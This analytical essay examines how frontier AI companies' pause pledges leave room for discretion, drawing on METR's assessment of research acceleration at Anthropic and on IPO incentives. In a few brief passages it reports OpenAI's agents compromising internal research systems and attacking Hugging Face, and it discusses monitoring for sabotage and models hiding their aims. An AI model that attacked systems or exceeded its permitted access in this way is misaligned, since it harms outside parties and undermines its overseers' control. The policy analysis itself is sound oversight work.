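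Anthropic has now applied some of this wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 10 November 2026, in which the company says it has met its research-automation threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

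Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect". That flexible phrase made the rule stricter here. Benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for them would act late.

However, the same phrase makes the delay clauses harder to apply. They depend on Anthropic having a highly capable model, or being about to have one, while an expected pace alone can meet the threshold. The filing did not specify which future models the company had in mind or when they would arrive. Even if a model were imminent, Anthropic would have no duty to delay if it had a close competitor. For now, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, logging and analysing its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and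 reports with outside review, but not to stopping.

Small changes in wording matter a great deal when the measurements are this close to the threshold. Anthropic said in August that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

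Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) further required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. Since July, that acceleration must seem likely, and two honest people could look at the same data and disagree about whether it is.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has no explicit halt clause. Before release, a governance body inside Google must find that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company has also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, which could excuse it from almost any of the framework's other commitments.

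Meta's February 2025 promise to stop development applied only if a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on the company's list and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that has no threshold for automated AI research. The company promised to shut down a running system temporarily if leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The word "unjustifiably" allows xAI to accept a higher chance if it thinks the benefits are worth it.

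Recent statements by the leaders of the two largest developers are worded even more loosely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he adds that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". The only trigger for this pledge is a change in the company's beliefs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This could become a strict rule once somebody finds a way to measure that relative capability.

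### Six kinds of discretion

The table sorts the clauses by what they leave to the company's judgement.

| Kind of discretion | Examples | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Vague trigger | OpenAI: a superhuman research scientist, or a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. Google DeepMind: progress substantially faster than before | Whether the promise applies yet |
| Vague remedy | OpenAI: halt until it has specified Critical safeguards. Anthropic: delay "as needed" to make a strong argument | What stops, and when it restarts |
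| Exit tied to rivals | OpenAI: may lower its requirements after a rival's release. Anthropic: no delay without a significant lead, unless all close rivals are safe | Whether a competitor's behaviour excuses its own |
| Standard relative to existing risk | Meta: only dangers its model uniquely enables. OpenAI: an adjustment must not meaningfully add to overall risk | How much danger to treat as already there |
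| Leadership override | Anthropic: the chief executive and the official responsible for the RSP make the final decision. OpenAI: its leadership decides after internal advice, and the board can reverse it | Whether to accept the remaining risk |
| Power to amend | Anthropic: the board, after consulting the Trust. OpenAI: its leadership, after internal advice | Whether the promise still exists |

A company that wants to continue can take advantage of a loose trigger, lower the standard for restarting, or rewrite the policy the week before a pause would begin. Any one of these is enough, so tightening one or two achieves little if the company can still use another.

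The fourth kind is the easiest for a single company to defend, but it works badly when every company uses it. If five developers are equally dangerous, each can truthfully say that the other four would create most of the danger anyway. All five then continue, and the danger is as large as if none had made a promise. Anthropic partly guards against this by acknowledging when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

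### A tighter clause

OpenAI could rewrite its halt clause as follows:

> If OpenAI cannot show that all its models are below the Critical level for AI self-improvement, it will within seven days stop training stronger models and stop using the models in question for AI research. It will resume when an outside assessor it cannot dismiss confirms that safeguards OpenAI published at least 90 days earlier are in place and working. It will give at least twelve months' notice before weakening this clause.

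Under this wording, somebody still has to judge what counts as showing that a model is below the level. But doubt now weighs against continuing, and OpenAI no longer decides alone when to restart.

OpenAI would give up a lot under this rule. It would sometimes halt for a false alarm, lose its best research tool while it waited, and have to show commercial secrets to the assessor. It could no longer lower its requirements because a rival had released something dangerous. If a similar rule had covered hacking, OpenAI could not have resumed the work it paused in early August until 30 November, 90 days after it published its safeguards on 1 September. The company could have avoided most of that wait by publishing the safeguards before it needed them, and encouraging early publication is a good reason to include the 90-day requirement.

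### What rigid rules cost

Companies have good reasons not to write every clause this way. Anthropic found that the three-month testing interval in its first RSP led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of better methods, and that finishing one round three days late improved it. Anthropic also replaced some placeholder tests of its models' ability to work independently with tests it considered stronger, though under one reading of the old policy it should have amended the policy first. Following that reading would have meant using the weaker tests or waiting for an amendment.

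A precise threshold can also measure the wrong thing. A rule written in 2023 might have required a halt once AI wrote most of a company's code, because that would have sounded like automated research at the time. Anthropic would have reached that point by June 2026, when it still estimated its acceleration at less than a factor of two. A company forced to halt over a measure it no longer believed in would probably have changed the rule, and other developers would have learned to avoid precise promises.

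Strict wording also makes a company more likely to keep its pledge in one way and less likely in another. It raises the penalty for breaking the pledge, because outsiders can recognise a breach more easily. But if it makes the halt longer, it also raises what the company would gain by continuing. The company in the earlier example pauses because H = 6 and P = 8 together exceed G = 10. If stricter wording raises P to 10 but doubles G to 20, the company continues, because H and P then total only 16. A company may therefore be more likely to keep a promise to halt for a shorter time, if everyone could see a breach, than a promise to halt for years.

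Discretion can also lead to caution. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary. A company with a loose policy can still hold back, but outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy and cannot tell from it how long the pause will last.

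### When flexibility is compatible with credibility

Flexible wording weakens a pledge less when someone outside the company controls how that flexibility is used. If an outside assessor must approve exceptions, the company can still escape a badly drafted rule, but only by persuading someone who gains nothing from letting the company continue. Anthropic's rule that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some risk reports is a small step in this direction. But the board is part of the company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

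A company can also keep the power to amend its promise if it has to give notice and reasons. Anthropic publishes its reasons but need not give notice. OpenAI's practice is weaker. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned that the list of changes attached to the 2025 version was incomplete. California requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks within 30 days after making it. The law does not require a halt clause, and OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

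The notice required for a rewrite has to be longer than the warning a company gets that its threshold is near. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might imminently meet its threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so. A week's notice would have left time for a rewrite between the two filings, while a month's would not. Since the company's staff probably knew the threshold was near well before investors did, a year would be much safer.

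A company could apply a notice period only to changes that loosen its policy, so that it could still tighten the policy immediately in response to new dangers. Anthropic already has a mild rule of this kind. It says it will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Replacing "strive to avoid" with a fixed notice period, and applying it to the delay clauses as well, would restrict Anthropic only when it wanted to weaken the goals or the clauses.

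## Who decides that the threshold has been reached

A company that measures its own progress toward the threshold can avoid even a strictly worded pledge by concluding that its models fall just short. This can happen without anyone lying, because the speed of AI research is hard to measure and people who stand to lose a lot from a conclusion usually ask for more evidence before they accept it.

Each company controls what it measures, where it sets the cut-off and how it interprets an ambiguous result. OpenAI's leadership decides, after internal advice, whether a model has reached the level at which the company promised to halt. Anthropic's case is better documented because the company let the evaluator METR examine internal data from August to October 2026. Anthropic no longer has to pause at its threshold, so it had less to lose from an unwelcome finding than OpenAI would.

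### What to measure

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that, if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

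*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, answered with emoji, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

These figures can all be roughly right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why progress can double only if researchers speed up by much more. Suppose models had been improving by 10 points a year, 5 from more computing power and 5 from better methods. If computing power still adds 5, doubling progress to 20 points requires 15 from better methods, three times as much as before. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it without more computing power for experiments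 takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easier ideas, though these numbers are all very uncertain.

A pledge tied to researchers' productivity would therefore have taken effect well before one tied to the pace of progress. Anthropic had good reasons to choose the pace of progress, but that choice also gives the company more time before its pledge applies.

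Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) concluded in May that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company also relied substantially on unpublished internal tests and monitoring.

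### What Anthropic said in August

In its August risk report, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor comes from the research-automation threshold in Anthropic's RSP. Reaching the threshold requires more safety work and reporting but no pause.

Anthropic narrowed that threshold on 8 July, and its *Risk Report* (2026) was the first to apply the new version. METR's review of the report concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so the company changed the threshold a week before the date for which it assessed itself. It may have had good reasons, but a company about to assess itself against a threshold is in a poor position to change it.

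METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa writes that the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought a public figure of about 2 would have been more informative.

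Anthropic did tell the public that it was less confident than before that it was under the threshold, as SiliconANGLE reported, and nothing it is known to have published was false. But someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have assumed a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was not slowing development broadly, although it did not plan to release a model that appeared stronger than its best public one.

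### What METR found

METR published its own findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

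Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone would fit steady progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared. Adding scores from the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's own safety documents, to about 1.9. An outside evaluator can make that correction only if the company shares the internal scores.

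METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

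The interval allows only for error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph as a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, and found that this also fitted the data quite well. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

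METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The RSP requires a doubling, which is the harder condition to meet, and requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of it. METR's guess would satisfy the second condition easily even if it were much too high.

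METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, they also include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That redaction matters because METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

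Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the RSP, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to speed up their research. This is a real difficulty because the best evidence that a company has sped up its research may be a description of how it did so. METR did not endorse the argument and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

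### Why a cut-off at 2 decides little

METR's figures can be turned into a rough chance that Anthropic had crossed a factor of 2. Assume that the true factor follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Put the median at 1.9 and take the spread from METR's interval. This is a simplification for illustration, not METR's own calculation. The standard deviation of the logarithm is

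σ = ln(2.8 / 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.16.

The cut-off is ln(2 / 1.9) ≈ 0.05 above the median, or about a third of σ, so the true factor has a roughly 37 per cent chance of being above 2.

If Anthropic had set its threshold at 1.5, the chance of having crossed it would be 93 per cent. At 2.5 it would be 4 per cent. At 5, the speed-up in model improvement that one of OpenAI's tests requires, it would be practically zero. The choice of method matters as much as the choice of threshold. In the table, the spread stays the same and only the median changes.

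| Median | Where it comes from | Chance that the factor is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1% |
| 1.63 | dprkay's growth rate after a one-time jump | 10% |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 37% |
| 2.05 | The middle of METR's interval on a logarithmic scale | 56% |

An analyst could defend whichever median supported the conclusion they hoped for, since either of the lower two would suggest that Anthropic was below the threshold and the highest would suggest that it was above. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the published assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

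With this spread, Anthropic could be 95 per cent sure that the true value was below 2 only if its estimate were under about 1.5. A critic could be equally sure that it was above 2 only if the estimate were over about 2.6. For estimates in between, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case.

A company and the public can disagree about whether to pause even if they agree on every estimate. Suppose that passing the threshold unprepared would do ten times as much harm as pausing unnecessarily. The public would want a pause whenever the chance of having passed the threshold exceeded one in eleven. If the company bore all the harm of an unnecessary pause but only a tenth of the harm of passing the threshold unprepared, it would pause only when the chance exceeded one in two. If the chance were 37 per cent, the public would want a pause but the company would continue.

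Doubt about whether the threshold has been reached also makes it harder to punish a company that breaks its pledge, because outsiders cannot be sure that it did. Better tests may not remove this doubt. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

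Despite this doubt, Anthropic told investors five days after METR's assessment appeared that it had met its threshold, basing the finding partly on what it expected from future models. That counts against the simplest version of the objection, that a company will always find itself just short. But the finding required no pause, and Zinner points out that forecasts for future models were among the material Anthropic had kept METR from publishing. Outsiders therefore cannot check this finding any better than one in the company's favour, even though it went against the company. On 2 November, Anthropic had also admitted to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

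### What embedded evaluators can do

When Amodei called for pacing in September, he proposed embedded evaluators as a remedy, and Anthropic has promised them employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Amodei asked governments to require other leading developers to give evaluators the same access. METR has investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but an inquiry into one incident is much narrower than continuing access.

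METR began its work at Anthropic a month before Amodei made this promise. Its access was unusually broad but temporary, and, as Lorica notes, it did not include unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models. An evaluator with employee-like access could follow a new model from its first days of internal use, whereas METR mostly reconstructed events from records and interviews.

METR's publication terms have improved. In October, Anthropic could veto or redact any part of METR's review of another section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether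 important findings depended on the missing material.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It depends on Anthropic more for access than for money, since it cannot repeat the work if Anthropic refuses it access again. So far Anthropic does not seem to have punished criticism. METR criticised the February report in May, and by August it had far more access.

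Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot choose or dismiss those supervisors, and their regulator can order it to stop a dangerous practice. Embedded evaluators can report what they find, but nothing in Amodei's description lets them stop anything, and Anthropic has no general pause pledge for them to invoke. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making everything beyond the evaluators themselves depend on the rest of the industry.

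Reporting makes a broken promise easier to discover, which raises the penalty for breaking it. But readers cannot see most of the evidence, so they can act on a report only as far as they trust the evaluator. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers examine the full assessment. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's judgement without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

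A company that wanted to bind itself could promise to stop using its newest models for AI research whenever the evaluator put the chance of having crossed the threshold above 20 per cent, and to resume when the chance fell below that level or the evaluator confirmed that the safeguards worked. Given the rough figure of 37 per cent, this rule would have stopped Anthropic in October. The evaluator would need a fixed term, so that the company could not dismiss it over an unwelcome estimate. It would need to publish only the probability, not any secrets. A halt triggered at just over 20 per cent would be a false alarm about four times in five, so companies would probably accept the rule only if the evaluator could quickly confirm that the safeguards worked.

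## Companies that aim to build what they pledge to pause at

A false alarm would be especially unwelcome to a company trying to reach the threshold. OpenAI has promised to halt if a model can fully automate AI research, and has also set a date for building an automated AI researcher.

### OpenAI's two dates

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The Information attributed the same two dates to Pachocki. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported in March that OpenAI had made this goal its "North Star" for the next few years, and that Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

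OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company reached the first goal on time by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven had given the same task length but described the intern as "autonomous", so OpenAI may have met a slightly easier goal than the one it had set.

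The agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) still often need human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

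OpenAI could reach its second goal, an AI researcher that works under human supervision, without triggering its pledge, because its Critical level requires a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold speed-up. But the goal and the threshold could be very close. OpenAI measures both, and it has a reason to announce early that it has reached the goal and to delay finding that it has reached the threshold. It has published both, so it will at least face awkward questions if it unveils a "legitimate AI researcher" in 2028 and rates the same model below Critical.

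### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic has published forecasts rather than a target date. Its co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

In June Anthropic reported its models' progress on a standard test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

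Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models to suggest a next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude was therefore becoming useful for catching researchers' mistakes, but its judgement was still well short of theirs at their best.

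Anthropic wrote in June that full recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable", but it seems to have presented it to investors more as a plan. As Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of its business and claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The company also lists recursive self-improvement among its risk factors, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

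Google DeepMind and Meta have also reported early steps toward automating AI research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve, its AI system for discovering algorithms, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. Two months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. Neither company gave a date for a fully automated researcher in those announcements.

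### The pledge falls due when stopping costs most

These plans give critics a simple argument against believing the pledges:

1. A company raises money and hires people on the promise that it will automate AI research.
2. The company becomes most valuable when it succeeds.
3. Its pledge requires it to stop at about that point.

If all three are true, the pledge falls due when the company's gain from continuing (G) is at its highest.

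Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it promised in September 2023 to pause, according to the commentary *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Investors valued it at $965 billion in late May 2026, Quartz reported. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

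The shares closed that day at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion, probably because they counted different classes of shares or options. A pause that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost its owners $0.4 billion in 2023 and would now cost them between $130 billion and $175 billion.

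It is less clear how much of this value depends on automating AI research. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $67 billion, and investors were paying between 19 and 26 times that. The price is high, but people have other reasons to pay it for a company that grows so fast. Gruber (2026) therefore goes too far when he argues, in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, that the share sale makes sense only to someone who thinks Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence. The better evidence for the second premise is Anthropic's own claim, as Mowshowitz reads it, that its business loses unless it closes the loop.

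OpenAI has postponed its own share sale, citing safety concerns. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that people now expected it in 2027. The delay spares OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but a sale in 2027 would fall between the target dates for the company's two research goals, when the automated researcher would be one of its main attractions for investors.

xAI already belongs to a listed company. Its parent, SpaceX, raised about $75 billion in June and ended its first day of trading worth $2.1 trillion, though SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its price is a poor guide to what investors expect from AI.

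### Who could still stop a listed company

A pause would probably not bankrupt Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It could also keep selling its existing models after it stopped training new ones.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power are a heavier burden. 虎嗅网 puts them at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion in total. If the lower figure is spread evenly, Anthropic owes between $53 billion and $66 billion a year whether or not it trains anything. Its cash would cover about two years of these payments even if it sold nothing. By pausing, it would mainly lose ground to its rivals.

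Ordinary shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to continue, either. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, through a special share that carries no right to profits.

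The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge that Anthropic is a hypocrite, since the company had already made a real sacrifice for one of its safety positions. It focuses on who will have the authority to stop work on the next model once the company is public. Formally, the founders and the board will have it, which is better than leaving it to shareholders who want a quick return. But the prospectus does not require anyone to use that authority at a particular threshold, and founders and staff who own ordinary shares also lose money when the price falls.

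Noah Giansiracusa, who is more suspicious of Anthropic's motives, told Scientific American that the company's June proposal for an optional slowdown was not "a genuine call to slow down". The magazine noted that the proposal came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. The timing is weak evidence, because a sincerely worried company might also have wanted to warn people before selling them shares. The commercial argument does not depend on anyone being insincere.

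### Goals with conditions attached

A company can answer that it never promised to automate research regardless of the risk. OpenAI says it wants to build its automated researcher safely, and that whether to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on "informed democratic choices". It admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says it will slow or stop when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk.

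OpenAI names no test result or missing safeguard that would postpone its March 2028 goal for an automated researcher. Its September account does not connect the date to the halt clause in the company's own framework.

Anthropic is no more specific. It wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specified none of these for itself. Clark told CNN, as Quartz reported, that he felt he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. He was talking about the whole industry, but Anthropic had removed one of its own checks on development four months earlier.

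OpenAI could set a real condition in one sentence, by announcing that the date will slip unless an outside assessor confirms by the end of 2027 that its monitoring catches nearly all deliberate attempts at sabotage by its own agents. The best time to announce this would be before the share sale, because investors who knew about the condition would pay somewhat less for the shares and have less reason to feel cheated by a delay. Selling shares on an unconditional goal makes a company's pledge harder to keep.

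### Automated researchers for safety

The best reason to want an automated AI researcher is that it could also do safety research. OpenAI makes this argument, and Anthropic has some evidence for it. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

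However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. So agents can already speed up safety research that somebody knows how to score, but much of the work that matters most near the threshold is harder to score, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its aims. Anthropic is least certain about how alignment would turn out once AI builds its own successors. It thinks the models might discover new solutions, or their rare misbehaviour might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

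The argument also depends on how much of the automated work goes to safety. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of them in safety, and gets 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Assume for simplicity that an agent's workday is equal to a person's. If the agents are divided in the same proportion as the staff, safety gets 82 workdays each day and everything else gets 328. Both have grown about fourfold, so safety work is no nearer to catching up. If half of the agents worked on safety, it would get 175 workdays and everything else would get 235.

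Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account gives the share of AI work that serves safety. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, any of which could include safety research. Anthropic reports how much code Claude writes but not how much of that code serves safety.

OpenAI reports that between 20 July and 6 August, after its agents had compromised its research systems, most of the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments with Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. It then restricted Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent and computing for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. Those figures imply that the total fell by about 2 per cent.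 OpenAI does not say how much of the redirected computing went to safety. It concludes that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses", and that any discussion of pacing should cover those uses.

A company could promise that, at the threshold, its automated researchers will work only on safeguards until these are good enough. Without such a rule, the safety argument makes a pledge harder to believe, because the company can use it to justify running its best research tool just when it had promised to stop. Even with the rule, someone would have to check the work, since many methods that make a model easier to control also make it more useful.

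### Having something to pause

Defenders of the leading companies also point out that a developer without the capability has nothing to pause. A small company's promise never to automate AI research would change nobody's plans, while a company at the frontier can offer its rivals a real concession and tell governments about the danger from direct experience.

That is a good reason for a careful company to stay near the frontier, but a much weaker one for building its business around crossing the threshold. The bargaining power is useful only if others believe the company might stop. Anthropic's June offer to pause depends on its rivals pausing too. If it has told investors that it loses without recursive self-improvement, its rivals can infer that it will not stop first. They can be more confident that it would stop if they did, because a joint pause would not give anyone else the lead.

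## Whether the pledges cover internal use of models

Rivals would also need to know whether Anthropic had stopped, and they could not learn that from its product launches. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, gives it to its own researchers on 5 March and releases it on 1 June. By the release date, the researchers have been using the model for 88 days to help build its successor. A pledge that restricts only release does not apply until that date, and does not apply at all if the company never releases the model.

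Whether a pledge covers internal use matters less for most of the dangers in safety frameworks, since outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model unless somebody steals it. But a company can automate AI research with only its own staff and chips. Internal use can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Is release really the riskier step?

Developers have withheld models from the public while continuing to use them internally. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, thinks internal use is riskier than public release. He argues that if a company doubts its monitoring would catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon, it should not trust that monitoring to catch AI agents poisoning the next model's training data. He adds that the next model will be able to do everything the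 current one can, and more.

Patel claims that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. The argument works well for alignment and monitoring, since a model that deceives its users is at least as dangerous when it has access to its developer's training code as when it serves customers. But the claim is too broad, because jailbreak filters mainly guard against malicious outsiders, and a company can keep outsiders away by limiting the model to vetted employees.

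Patel therefore proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals could not use it for theirs. Under this rule, Anthropic's November pause on releasing new advanced models would also have prevented the company from using those models in its research.

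In the LessWrong post *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) supports the idea but is less convinced that a trouble-free public release would show that a model was safe to use for building its successor. That doubt seems right, because customers do not give a model access to its successor's training. The rule would also tempt companies to release models too early to start the waiting period sooner.

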